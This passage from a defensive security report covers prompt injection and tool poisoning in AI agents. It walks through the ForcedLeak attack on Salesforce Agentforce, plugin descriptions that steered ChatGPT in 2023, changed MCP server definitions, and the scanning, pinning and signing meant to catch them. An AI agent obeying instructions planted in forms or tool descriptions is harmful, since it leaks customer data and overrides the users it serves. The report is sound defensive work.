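| Keep the form's free text away from the agent | The hidden instructions never reach the model | The agent cannot summarise what the customer wrote |
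| Let the agent read only the lead in question | The attacker gets back only their own submission | The agent cannot compare leads |
| Block outside images and links in the agent's output | The details stay inside Salesforce | Employees lose some useful links |
| Remove the expired domain from the approved list | The browser refuses to request the image | None |

The last change is the easiest to make but protects against the least, since another expired domain would reopen the same route. Limiting the agent to one lead looks like the strongest option for routine enquiries, because the limit would hold however the attacker worded the instructions, as long as Salesforce enforced it outside the model.

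Salesforce's fixes focused on stopping data from leaving. Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* says that patches were in place by 8 September. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and corrected its list of allowed domains. It also began to enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI, which stops their agents from sending output to unapproved addresses.

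This blocks the route Noma used and would also block a new domain that an attacker registered for the purpose. It does not stop an agent from following instructions in a customer's enquiry. *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security*, by Varonis, another security vendor, says that structural fixes to the way agents process their context "remain elusive". An agent that could also send email might leak data that way, and a list of web addresses would not necessarily cover it.

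A reviewer who examined the form, the agent's database access and the list of domains separately could have found nothing wrong except the lapsed domain registration. To find the attack, the reviewer needed to ask who could write text that the agent reads, what else the agent could read at that moment, and where its output could go. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Noma first established that the agent would process arbitrary instructions. A customer could have checked this, and so helped answer the first question, by submitting its own web form with an odd but harmless request in the description.

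## How ChatGPT's business version reviews and limits plugins

A business using a ready-made assistant can set only the limits the maker provides. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to organisations under its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, which have different plugin controls. OpenAI first added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and within months researchers had examined the plugins it had accepted into its store.

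### The plugin store of 2023

In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin ran on its developer's server and came with two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model. Enabling the plugin added the description for the model to the context window. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) read the descriptions and technical specifications of 268 plugins that were in the store on 6 June 2023, plus a few later ones. They started with a list of ways in which plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. When a plugin looked capable of an attack on the list, they installed it, tried the relevant function and revised the list if necessary.

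The table gives some of their counts. The rows may overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| What the plugin had the potential to do | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of the model or the chat session | 6 |
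| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

These are counts of risky capabilities, not attacks. The researchers did not attack anyone, and they caution that a risky plugin could be the result of a bug or careless design rather than malice.

One of the six plugins that could take control of a session was AMZPRO, which helped users write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description included an instruction to always reply in English. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT replied only in English for the rest of the session, even if the user never used the plugin. This was only a nuisance, but two years later Invariant Labs used the same mechanism to redirect an email.

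In its plugin's description, Expedia told ChatGPT to use the plugin for any travel question, with "ALWAYS" and "ANY" in capitals. Iqbal and colleagues enabled it alongside two competing travel plugins and asked for a flight, and ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which service they preferred. They did not repeat the request with a milder description, so the capitals may not have been the cause. Tira, a shop, told users that it sold beauty products but left this out of the description for the model, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. A reviewer who read only the description for users would have missed the omission.

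*LLM Platform Security* calls OpenAI's review process "frail". Its best evidence is that plugins in the store broke OpenAI's rules. The rules prohibited plugins from including instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, but one plugin returned a field created for such instructions. They also prohibited the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin" in descriptions, which a simple text search would have caught, but the description from edX, an online course provider, contained both.

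The evidence on how many people review plugins is weaker. The researchers state that a single person reviewed every plugin, but their source is a social media post about having to test hundreds of plugins personally. They also never tested the review process directly, because submitting a malicious plugin might have harmed real users.

OpenAI thanked the researchers but concluded that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the risk extended to users and other plugins. They also recommended that the platform host plugins' code itself, so that a plugin could not change undetected after review.

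### What a plugin contains now

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) describes plugins that can bundle several "apps", OpenAI's current name for its connectors, with tool servers, instructions and code. A plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must include a manifest, a file that gives the plugin's name, version and description and points to its other parts.

| Part of the plugin | What it adds | Who controls it |
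|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Access to other business systems | The administrator enables them, users usually sign in, and the outside system's permissions still apply |
| MCP settings | Tool servers that the agent may start or contact | The plugin's author writes them; in Codex, an administrator can restrict which servers users may enable |
| Skills | Instructions for a kind of task | The author writes them, and the business decides whether to enable the plugin |
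| Hooks | Scripts that run at set events | The author writes them, and the business should review them first |
| Default prompts | Suggested requests, supplied with the installation details | The author |

A hook is the most powerful of these parts because the model has no chance to refuse it, whereas it might ignore a malicious skill. The hook's script runs every time its event occurs, for example when the user submits a prompt, or when the agent is about to use a tool or requests permission.

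OpenAI explains that Codex can also load hooks from a default file in the package, so reading the manifest is not enough to find every hook. A reviewer therefore has to open the whole package and check which commands the hooks and MCP servers run, which credentials they need and where they send data. The reviewer should also read any default prompt, which takes little time. If an employee accepts the suggested prompt, the plugin author's words would presumably reach the model as the employee's own request, with the employee's authority.

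Administrators have more control over connectors than over skills. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, disabling a connector blocks the features that depend on it but may leave the plugin installed, along with any skills that work without it. If a plugin contains only skills, administrators can choose which roles get it automatically. But once they enable it for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

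OpenAI seems to reason that a skill does not give access to outside systems by itself, but can still influence how the model uses an employee's connectors. If the bookkeeper's firm intended an invoicing skill only for the finance team, this setting would not prevent other employees from accessing it.

### Rules for the public directory

Developers must submit a plugin to OpenAI for review before offering it to the public. OpenAI first verifies the identity behind the name they plan to publish under, which should make impersonation like postmark-mcp's harder. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the submission portal also scans the plugin's MCP server and validates its tool definitions.

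OpenAI's content rules now cover most of the tricks from the earlier cases. They prohibit text for the model that seeks secrets, directs unauthorised data transfers, overrides safeguards or conceals what the plugin does, even if the text is encoded. Plugins may not manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins, which would rule out shadowing and asking to be preferred over competitors. In its rules for tools, OpenAI also bars descriptions that disparage other services or recommend using the tool more broadly than the user intended, and it advises against names such as "best" and "official".

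Expedia's 2023 description would almost certainly fail this test. AMZPRO's is harder to classify because its request to reply in English steals nothing and doesn't affect the choice of tools. A reviewer who noticed the request could object that it goes beyond the user's task.

The rule against steering the model's use of other plugins could also prohibit helpful cross-references between tools. It would be hard to enforce against true statements that happen to make the model call a tool more often, such as a note that the tool is actively maintained.

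These rules are far more specific than the ones Iqbal and colleagues found plugins breaking in 2023, but only a new test of listed plugins could show whether enforcement has improved as much as the wording.

### Custom servers

The directory's review does not cover servers that a business connects itself. OpenAI calls these custom MCP apps and states that it does not vet or certify them. It does screen prompts from custom servers, block known malicious domains, check actions that can change data, and monitor tool calls as they happen and afterwards. The whitepaper has no figures for how many malicious servers these measures catch or miss. It also gives no measurements to support its claim that training has "measurably increased" resistance to prompt injection.

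In June, only a workspace's owners and administrators could add a custom server, using a developer mode that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls "powerful but dangerous". Enterprise and Edu administrators can now let selected members connect servers for private testing, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. These members no longer have to turn on developer mode, but they must acknowledge a risk warning for each server. Publishing a server to the rest of the workspace still requires an administrator or owner.

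Private testing protects the tester less than it protects colleagues. OpenAI allows custom servers and directory plugins in the same conversation, so the model could receive an untested server's tool definitions alongside those of the tester's mail connector. ChatGPT applies a user's choice of connectors to only one message at a time, which should reduce this risk. A tester can reduce it further by trying a new server by itself in a conversation, using an account with no valuable data.

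### What an administrator can limit

The default settings depend on the plan. OpenAI enables a selected set of connectors in new Enterprise and Edu workspaces and generally leaves other new plugins and connectors off. On the Business plan, connectors start enabled, so a firm has to switch off those it does not want. Unlike an Enterprise customer, it cannot restrict a connector to particular roles.

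Administrators can then allow or block a connector's actions, which OpenAI divides into read and write actions. The bookkeeper's firm could let the accounts connector look up invoices but not change them. Some connectors do not offer these settings, so administrators can only allow or block the whole connector.

**Confirmation.** In June's whitepaper, OpenAI says that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system. Another part of the same document, however, says administrators may permit "broader app use". The newer help page settles the matter, and the answer is weaker than the promise. OpenAI lists four permission levels there:

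| Setting | When ChatGPT asks the user |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Before reading information or making changes |
| Allow read actions | Before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | It approves low-risk actions itself; it may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | No additional prompts |

OpenAI offers the last setting only for individual connectors that support it, not in the standard menu for the whole workspace. If the firm chose it for mail, a redirected invoice could go out without anyone seeing the address. Other safety checks would still apply, and OpenAI says it may block some especially risky actions outright, but a wrong address on an ordinary invoice may not look risky enough to be blocked.

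These settings apply only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Staff can also build Workspace Agents for particular jobs, and whoever builds an agent decides which of its actions need approval. So an administrator who has chosen "Always ask" still needs to check the agents that colleagues have built.

**Limits on tool inputs.** Enterprise administrators can also restrict the values that the model enters in a tool's fields, using what OpenAI calls parameter constraints. One of OpenAI's examples limits an email tool's recipient field to an approved domain. That limit would have stopped the redirected email in Invariant Labs' experiment if the attacker's address was outside the domain. ChatGPT enforces the rule outside the model, but the model is also given the rule in advance and can explain it to the user.

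The bookkeeper's work is harder to protect this way because customers use many domains. If one customer uses a public mail provider, allowing that provider's domain would also allow an attacker's account there. The administrator also has to apply the rule to the right field. A rule for the main recipient does not cover BCC. If the sending tool takes only a draft's identifier, the rule belongs on the tool that creates the draft.

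Administrators can limit what reaches the model by letting it search only messages from approved senders, or fetch code issues only from the company's own repositories. Either rule reduces the number of strangers who can put text in the context window, so it addresses the first step of an attack like ForcedLeak rather than trying to stop the data from leaving.

### What happens when an integration changes

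An approved connector may later gain new actions. According to OpenAI, when an administrator allows a connector's read actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that turns on future read actions. Allowing both reads and writes selects automatic approval for every new action. A firm that approved a mail connector when its only tool sent messages could therefore unknowingly approve a later tool that forwards whole folders.

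OpenAI's safeguard is a setting that holds new actions until an administrator reviews them. The outside system provides a second check if a new action needs a scope that the user has not granted. If the existing scopes cover the action, it could work immediately.

A reworded description of an existing action is easier to miss than a new action, which appears in a list. OpenAI's rules for such changes on custom servers are stricter than its default for new actions. When an administrator approves a custom server, ChatGPT stores what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. Enterprise and Edu administrators see a comparison of the old and new versions of any changed action, and new actions start disabled.

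Directory plugins work similarly, except that OpenAI reviews them. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer complained that a small edit to a description had not appeared in ChatGPT. A reply explained that ChatGPT uses the reviewed version, so the developer had to submit a new one for OpenAI to scan and review. This should stop a supplier from quickly replacing an approved description with a poisoned one, but the customer still depends on OpenAI's reviewer to judge whether the new wording is acceptable.

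A practical weakness of the frozen snapshot is that nobody tells the administrator when a server has changed. OpenAI says that calls may fail if the live server no longer matches the snapshot, and that the error messages do not prompt anyone to review the update. A reply in *MCP App updates / notification* on OpenAI's developer forum calls this a known limitation. The first sign may be a bookkeeper complaining that invoices no longer go out. An administrator who wants to restore the service quickly may then not read the comparison closely.

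OpenAI says the snapshot covers tools and inputs, but does not mention the server's instructions field, which can also carry text to the model. A snapshot of definitions also could not reveal a change in the server's code, like the one in postmark-mcp. Limits on inputs would not help against such a change either, because they apply only to the call that ChatGPT sends.

### Messages that do not appear in the chat

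Some custom connectors include a widget, an interactive panel inside the conversation. If a bookkeeper selects an invoice there, the widget can identify it to the model with a "whisper", a message that does not appear as a turn in the chat. The bookkeeper then does not have to type the invoice number, but whispers also let the widget's developer put text that the user cannot see into the context window.

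OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted and monitors them as it monitors users' prompts. A whisper cannot carry out an action or fetch more data by itself, because the model has to make a tool call with the user's existing permissions. By default, the widget's code can contact only the servers that its developer has declared.

These safeguards limit the damage a plugin can do more than its influence on the model's answers. A plugin's hidden instruction could be to recommend one supplier or leave a warning out of a summary, and the model could do either without a tool call. According to the whitepaper, the user's confirmation is meant to stop harmful changes, but the administrator may since have chosen a setting that requires confirmation less often.

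A reviewer can test for this by using the panel normally, then asking ChatGPT questions that the panel should not affect. Developers who build their own widgets can read the messages in the code. Everyone else has to rely on the supplier and on OpenAI's monitoring.

### Separate rules for Codex

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's controls for custom connectors do not directly govern Codex when programmers run it from the command line or a code editor, so restricting custom servers in ChatGPT does not restrict them there. It advises businesses to manage ChatGPT and Codex separately.

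Codex's safeguard is a policy file that administrators can distribute to staff. It can fix the rules for approving actions, confine the agent to a sandbox, restrict web searches and limit which MCP servers users may enable. The limit on MCP servers, which OpenAI describes as optional, might have blocked the tool server that Codex added in Forever Security's tests.

The table compares the three ways in which a tool server can reach an employee.

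| | Plugin from OpenAI's directory | Custom server in ChatGPT | Server set up directly in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before use | OpenAI reviews it | Automatic screening, but no vetting by OpenAI | The business has to arrange its own |
| Changed definitions | OpenAI reviews a new version | An administrator publishes the update | The whitepaper describes no frozen snapshot |
| Who may add it | Eligible members, if the administrator allows it | Administrators and, on some plans, authorised members | Users, within any limits in the policy file |
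| Confirmation | Depends on the permission setting | Depends on the permission setting | Depends on Codex's approval policy |
| Logs | Connector logs on eligible plans | Connector logs on eligible plans | A separate category of Codex activity |

### What the logs leave out

OpenAI's whitepaper gives the format of its connector logs. Each entry records the time, the user, the connector and usually the conversation, as well as the request sent to the connector or the response. If an invoice goes to the wrong address, these logs could help an investigator find out what the model had read.

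The log format has no field for the tool definition in use at the time. If a tool's description had told the model to change the recipient, the log could show the wrong recipient but not the instruction that caused the change. The format also lists no separate field for the action's name, although the request itself might include it. The sample response contains only the titles and addresses of two documents. If other responses look the same, an investigator could see which documents ChatGPT had found but would have to open them to look for planted instructions, and someone could have edited them since.

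A business can fill part of this gap by saving a dated copy of every definition when it approves a connector or an update. An investigator could then match a log entry to the version in use that day. This works best for custom servers, because an administrator controls when new definitions take effect.

The business has to set up the logs in advance, because OpenAI does not fill in earlier activity afterwards. OpenAI also keeps the files for only 30 days, so a firm that discovers a problem after two months will have only the records it has exported. The compliance section of *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that the service is available only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces and that coverage varies by connector. But OpenAI claims on another help page that it logs all connector calls, so an administrator should make a test call and look for the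 entry.

If OpenAI suspects that a connector is malicious, it can disable the connector or its widget immediately, remove it from the directory and notify affected Enterprise administrators. This is an advantage over npm, where deleting postmark-mcp left installed copies running. Disabling a connector does not recover data it has already sent out. The whitepaper describes these powers for ChatGPT's interactive connectors, but Codex keeps plugins in a folder on the user's computer, so a business should be ready to remove those copies itself.

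### OpenAI's checklist for administrators

The whitepaper ends with a checklist of seven steps for introducing connectors:

1. Set up single sign-on, verify the company's domains and manage staff in groups.
2. Restrict which company accounts can connect, and to which workspaces.
3. Start with a pilot group of people with different permissions, and give them a fixed set of prompts.
4. Review each connector's actions and choose which ones to allow.
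5. Limit tool inputs for risky actions (optional).
6. Consider using the company's own encryption keys (optional).
7. Turn on the logs and check them for unexpected use.

The checklist is a sensible plan for controlling access. For example, OpenAI suggests that people with different permissions run the same prompts during the pilot, to confirm that nobody sees documents they could not open themselves. But the checklist doesn't include reading the tool descriptions, although elsewhere in the document OpenAI recommends inspecting a plugin's skills, servers and hooks. It also leaves out the setting for future actions and the review of later updates.

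The pilot could also test the plugin's influence with little extra work. The same people could run their prompts with and without the new plugin, including some prompts unrelated to it. Any change in the answers to the unrelated prompts would need an explanation. In 2023, this test would have revealed AMZPRO's influence as soon as somebody asked a question in French.

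## Scanning, pinning and signing tool definitions

OpenAI reviews the tool definitions in its own plugin directory, but a business that connects a server by another route has to check them itself. The MCP specification does not require clients to check the definitions they receive, and Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven clients they tested did no automatic checking. Researchers and security companies have proposed three procedures for checking definitions. Scanning checks a definition for signs of an attack, pinning detects changes since approval, and signing shows who published it.

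### A scanner with three rules

Shaikh and Montaruli, who tested poisoned tools across 12 set-ups, built a simple scanner that reads each tool's description when the server registers it. The scanner flags instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten public servers.

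| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| All three together | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first rule made every correct detection, and the other two only added false alarms. Six of the nine harmless descriptions flagged mentioned another tool on the same server for a good reason, such as recommending a better tool for text files. Shadowing also depends on one definition mentioning another tool, so a rule that ignored such references would miss real attacks. In some of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, the planted text was outside the description, for example in a tool's results, which this scanner does not check.

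With only 125 harmless descriptions, the 7.2% is a rough figure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

### Why most alarms would be false

If a company had 1,000 tools, 5 of them poisoned, a scanner with these error rates would catch about 2 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 72 of the 995 harmless tools. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm could get through all 74 in about 12 hours. The tools that passed are a bigger problem, because about 3 of them are poisoned. A clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe, since it lowers the chance that the tool is poisoned only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 330.

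Five in 1,000 may be far too high an estimate of how common tool poisoning is. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned source code for 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no openly poisoned tool definitions. But his scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched, and it could not detect disguised instructions. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

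Kraishan argues that such figures are not comparable unless researchers check how many of a scanner's alarms are correct. He checked 42 of his own scanner's alarms for command injection, a different weakness from tool poisoning, and found that 35 were false. He had no tool poisoning alarms to check. In *MalTool* (2026), two researchers inspected 200 real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

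If poisoned definitions are as rare as Kraishan's census suggests, nearly every alarm will be false. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, a scanner would wrongly flag almost 5,000 of the 69,027 tool definitions he recovered. A large company can still use a scanner to decide what to read first, but a firm with half a dozen servers would do better to read every definition.

### Scanners that use a language model

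A language model can judge what a passage means instead of matching patterns, but the 2026 evaluations do not show that this solves the problem of false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious skills and about 60 harmless ones. With its optional language model switched on, Cisco's Skill Scanner found 68 of the malicious skills (85%) but flagged 40 of the harmless ones (about 67%). Without the model it did slightly better on both counts, finding 91% and flagging 55%.

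The researchers' own system, which combines file analysis, test runs and AI agents, also found 68 malicious skills, with only five false alarms. This is a large improvement, although the researchers were comparing their own work with someone else's product. At the same rates, the system would catch about 4 of the 5 poisoned tools among the invented company's 1,000 and raise about 83 false alarms.

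Several scanners used together can disagree and still miss skills that deserve a flag. *After the Party* (2026) compared a model-based scanner, a conventional code scanner and VirusTotal on a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered, but all three flagged only 446. Judged against a reference standard, the model-based scanner found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, the highest share of the three. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a flag.

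*VIPER-MCP* (2026) explains one cause of false alarms. Cisco's AI Defense scanner used a model to judge tools by their descriptions rather than their code, so it labelled legitimate but powerful tools unsafe. An accounts tool whose description accurately says how it deletes invoices could be labelled unsafe for the same reason.

VIPER-MCP's scanner looks for weaknesses by tracing how outside input travels through a server's code, then confirms them by running the server. It raised no false alarms on the harmless servers in its test. However, it looks for careless programming, so it cannot replace a check for instructions planted in the text of tool definitions.

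*MindGuard* (2025) proposes monitoring the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the context window contributes to the next piece of output. It would be suspicious, for example, if the model's choice of recipient for an email depended heavily on a calculator tool's description. Shaikh and Montaruli put MindGuard's precision at 94–99%, so nearly all its alarms were correct. That figure would fall if attacks were much rarer in practice than in the test.

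MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which providers do not offer through their ordinary interfaces. A business could use it with an open model on its own machines, but a customer of a hosted assistant would need the provider to add something similar.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning does not require anyone to recognise an attack after the first review. It works as follows:

1. The host collects everything in a tool's definition, including the title, input and output schemas, and annotations. It should treat the server's instructions field the same way.
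2. It puts this text into a standard form, for example with the fields in a fixed order, so that a change in layout does not count as a change in content.
3. It calculates a hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the text does.
4. When a reviewer approves the tool, the host stores the hash and a copy of the text.
5. Each time the server lists its tools, the host calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one.
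6. If the two differ, the host blocks the tool and shows the reviewer the old and new versions.

Invariant Labs recommended pinning in April 2025. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 set-ups compared successive versions of a description. All 12 request the list of tools at most once per session, so the host has to keep a description's hash between sessions to detect a change.

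*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration of an attack that pinning can catch. Researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server had a harmless description at installation but switched to a harmful one after its second use, and the assistant then exposed the user's messages. A host that compared hashes at every listing would have blocked the new description before the model read it.

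The hash covers only the definition, so many other changes leave it the same.

| What changes or goes wrong | Does the definition's hash change? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The server rewrites a description | Yes | The comparison itself |
| A tool accepts new inputs | Yes, if the hash covers the input schema | The comparison itself |
| An update changes a local server's code or a package it depends on | No | Hashes of the installed packages |
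| A remote server's operator changes its code | No | Test calls and records from other systems |
| A tool result contains a stranger's instructions | No | Checks on results and on the calls that follow |
| The definition was already malicious at approval | No | Reading it before approval |

The hidden copies from postmark-mcp fall in the third row, so a hash of the npm package would have revealed that something had changed.

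*ProbeID* (2026) measured how much tools can change without a new version number by sending the same requests to tools on 16 servers over more than two months. From day 22, seven tools consistently gave results that differed from their original ones, although every recorded server version was identical. Different results do not necessarily indicate harm, since one tool reported current conditions, which should change. Repeated test calls are therefore more useful for tools that should always return the same answer.

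### The cost of asking again

Pinning produces many requests for approval. *SchemaCaps* (2026) counted 2,004 requests for existing tools in the updates it studied, including 807 where only a description or title had changed. Its method skips approval for such edits and requires new approval only when an update widens what a tool can accept, for instance when a recipient field limited to company addresses begins to accept any address.

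This would reduce interruptions, but a changed description is where tool poisoning would appear. SchemaCaps accepts this risk in order to ask less often, and describes full pinning as simpler and sound. A business worried about tool poisoning should keep the 807 requests. Many of them should be quick to check if the host highlights the changed words.

On 30 September 2026, SchemaCaps checked how existing software responded when an approved tool began to accept more inputs.

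| Software | Response to the wider definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript software kit 1.31.0 | Uses it without a comparison | Test and source code |
| Visual Studio Code 1.139.1 | Keeps the old approval, which is tied to the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Loads it; permission rules match the tool's name | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor 3.22 | Unknown, because the documentation does not cover changes | Documentation |
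| mcp-scan 0.4.2, a scanner | Gives no warning, because it hashes only the description | Test and source code |

Among the programs whose behaviour SchemaCaps could determine, only mcp-scan had any form of pinning, and it would have detected a new description but not the wider inputs. ChatGPT's frozen snapshot of a custom server is closer to full pinning. Users of other hosts may have to save the definitions and use a separate program to check them for changes.

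### What a signature proves

Pinning does not let a business verify who wrote the definition it first approved. *ETDI* (2025), by Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler, proposes signed definitions to address this. The supplier gives each definition a version number, lists the scopes the tool needs, and signs the whole text with a private key. The host checks the signature with the supplier's public key, and the user approves that version and its scopes. If anyone alters the text, the signature no longer matches. When the supplier releases a new version, it must sign the new definition and the user must approve it.

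ETDI also describes a version based on OAuth, in which an identity provider helps establish who the supplier is. The tool definition then lists the scopes the tool expects in the user's token, for example to show that the user has paid for the service. The host passes this token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the tool. If the tool is a separate service, forwarding the token appears to conflict with MCP's current rule that servers must not pass tokens on, so the design would need to change.

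A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed that exact text. It would have helped against postmark-mcp's impersonation of Postmark if the host knew which key belonged to Postmark. But the developer could have signed the package's definitions with their own key, and that signature would have stayed valid when the package began sending hidden copies of emails, because the change was in the code, not the definitions.

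Signing the code as well would cover that change but would not reveal its purpose. AWS itself released the version of Amazon Q that contained an intruder's instruction, so an AWS signature on it would have been genuine. A supplier can sign a compromised product without knowing it, or sign a malicious one deliberately. A signature is good evidence of origin, but someone still has to review the signed content.

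Signing also needs more cooperation than pinning. A business can store hashes without the supplier's help, but signing requires suppliers to manage keys and hosts to verify signatures. Kraishan reports that signing and proof of origin are still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

### Where defences are missing

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the tool server, the network, and the registries and supply chain that distribute servers. For each attack, it identifies the earliest layer that could stop it and a second layer that could limit the damage. It also maps existing academic and commercial defences to these layers. Most of these defences focus on tools, leaving gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain.

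The analysis covers what defences are designed to do, not how well they work, so a layer with many products may still be poorly protected. The gap in the host matters most for pinning, because the host receives every definition and can block a tool before the model reads it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point where software can control a call before it runs.

According to Kraishan's census, the public registry held 72,606 version records in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions. A business cannot use the registry to find out whether a tool's description has changed, so it has to save its own copies.

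The records do show that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. He recommends that clients pin the host's address and the package's hash, and warn the user if either changes.

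His data do not support his further claim that the server a typical user reviews at installation changes that same day. Among servers that changed, the median time from the first version to the first change was zero days, but that measures activity just after publication. Someone who installs a server months later reviews a later version, which may stay the same for some time.

### What official and community guidance asks for

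OWASP, a community organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main MCP risks, which was still in beta in November 2026. The list includes tool poisoning, tampering with software dependencies, poor logging, and "shadow" servers that staff run without approval. OWASP defines tool poisoning more broadly than most researchers do, to include compromised tools and their outputs. Reviewers can use the list to check that they have not missed a whole category of risk, but its short entries do not explain how to review a tool definition.

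A separate guide from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), is aimed more directly at businesses. It covers how to find trustworthy servers, isolate clients and set up an approval process, and emphasises minimal permissions and human oversight.

The NSA's guide has the most detailed advice of these documents on running MCP systems. It asks organisations to:

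- audit a server's code under their strictest review process, if they have one;
- run servers locally where possible, especially for private data;
- restrict each tool's access to files and networks, and send outgoing traffic through a filter;
- treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a review;
- log each call with its exact inputs and the identities involved;
- keep an inventory of servers and tools with their versions, and search the network for unapproved ones.

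The NSA's guide (NSA, 2026) also recommends signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time. This would protect messages from alteration or reuse, but a malicious server could still sign a message containing harmful text. The guide warns that a trusted server can often change without a new approval, but it does not recommend hashing tool definitions or comparing them with an approved copy. The NSA released the guide on 20 May, so its remarks about sessions predate the July revision, which removed sessions.

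The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, comes closer to recommending pinning. Its *Securing the Integration Protocol* summarises a guide that calls for lists of permitted servers, signed software, a recorded baseline of each server's capabilities, and checks for changes from that baseline. The guide also recommends blocking new capabilities until someone approves them. CIS wrote it with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, two security vendors that may benefit from demand for such controls. But a business can meet at least the approval requirement with settings that some hosts already offer.

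### A review sequence

With only a few connectors, the bookkeeper's firm could combine these procedures and do much of the work by hand, keeping the approved definitions as text files.

1. **Before approval.** Confirm on the supplier's own website that the server is genuine. Get the full definitions and server instructions as the model will receive them, and have someone who knows the work read them. Use a scanner to mark invisible characters and suggest what to read first, but don't treat a clean result as approval. For a local server, check the code as well. List who can write to the data the tools return, and which other tools will share the context window.
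2. **At connection.** Use a test account with no valuable data and the smallest set of scopes that will do the job. Check that the definitions match the ones the reviewer read, then repeat the check with the permissions that real users will have. Store the text and hash of each definition, the package's hash and the address of any remote server. Turn on confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. Send a test invoice and check the mail service's own log for unexpected recipients.
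3. **At each change.** Block any tool whose definition no longer matches, and read the differences even if only the description has changed. Keep new tools switched off until someone has reviewed them. Before installing new code, compare it with the approved version and repeat the test invoice. Let a named person approve urgent security fixes quickly, with a fuller review afterwards.
4. **In operation.** Log every call with its inputs, the user and the hash of the definition in use, so that an investigator can find the text the model had read. Repeat the test invoice at intervals, because a remote server's code can change without any notice. Check the inventory against new security warnings, look for servers that nobody approved, and disconnect those that staff no longer use.
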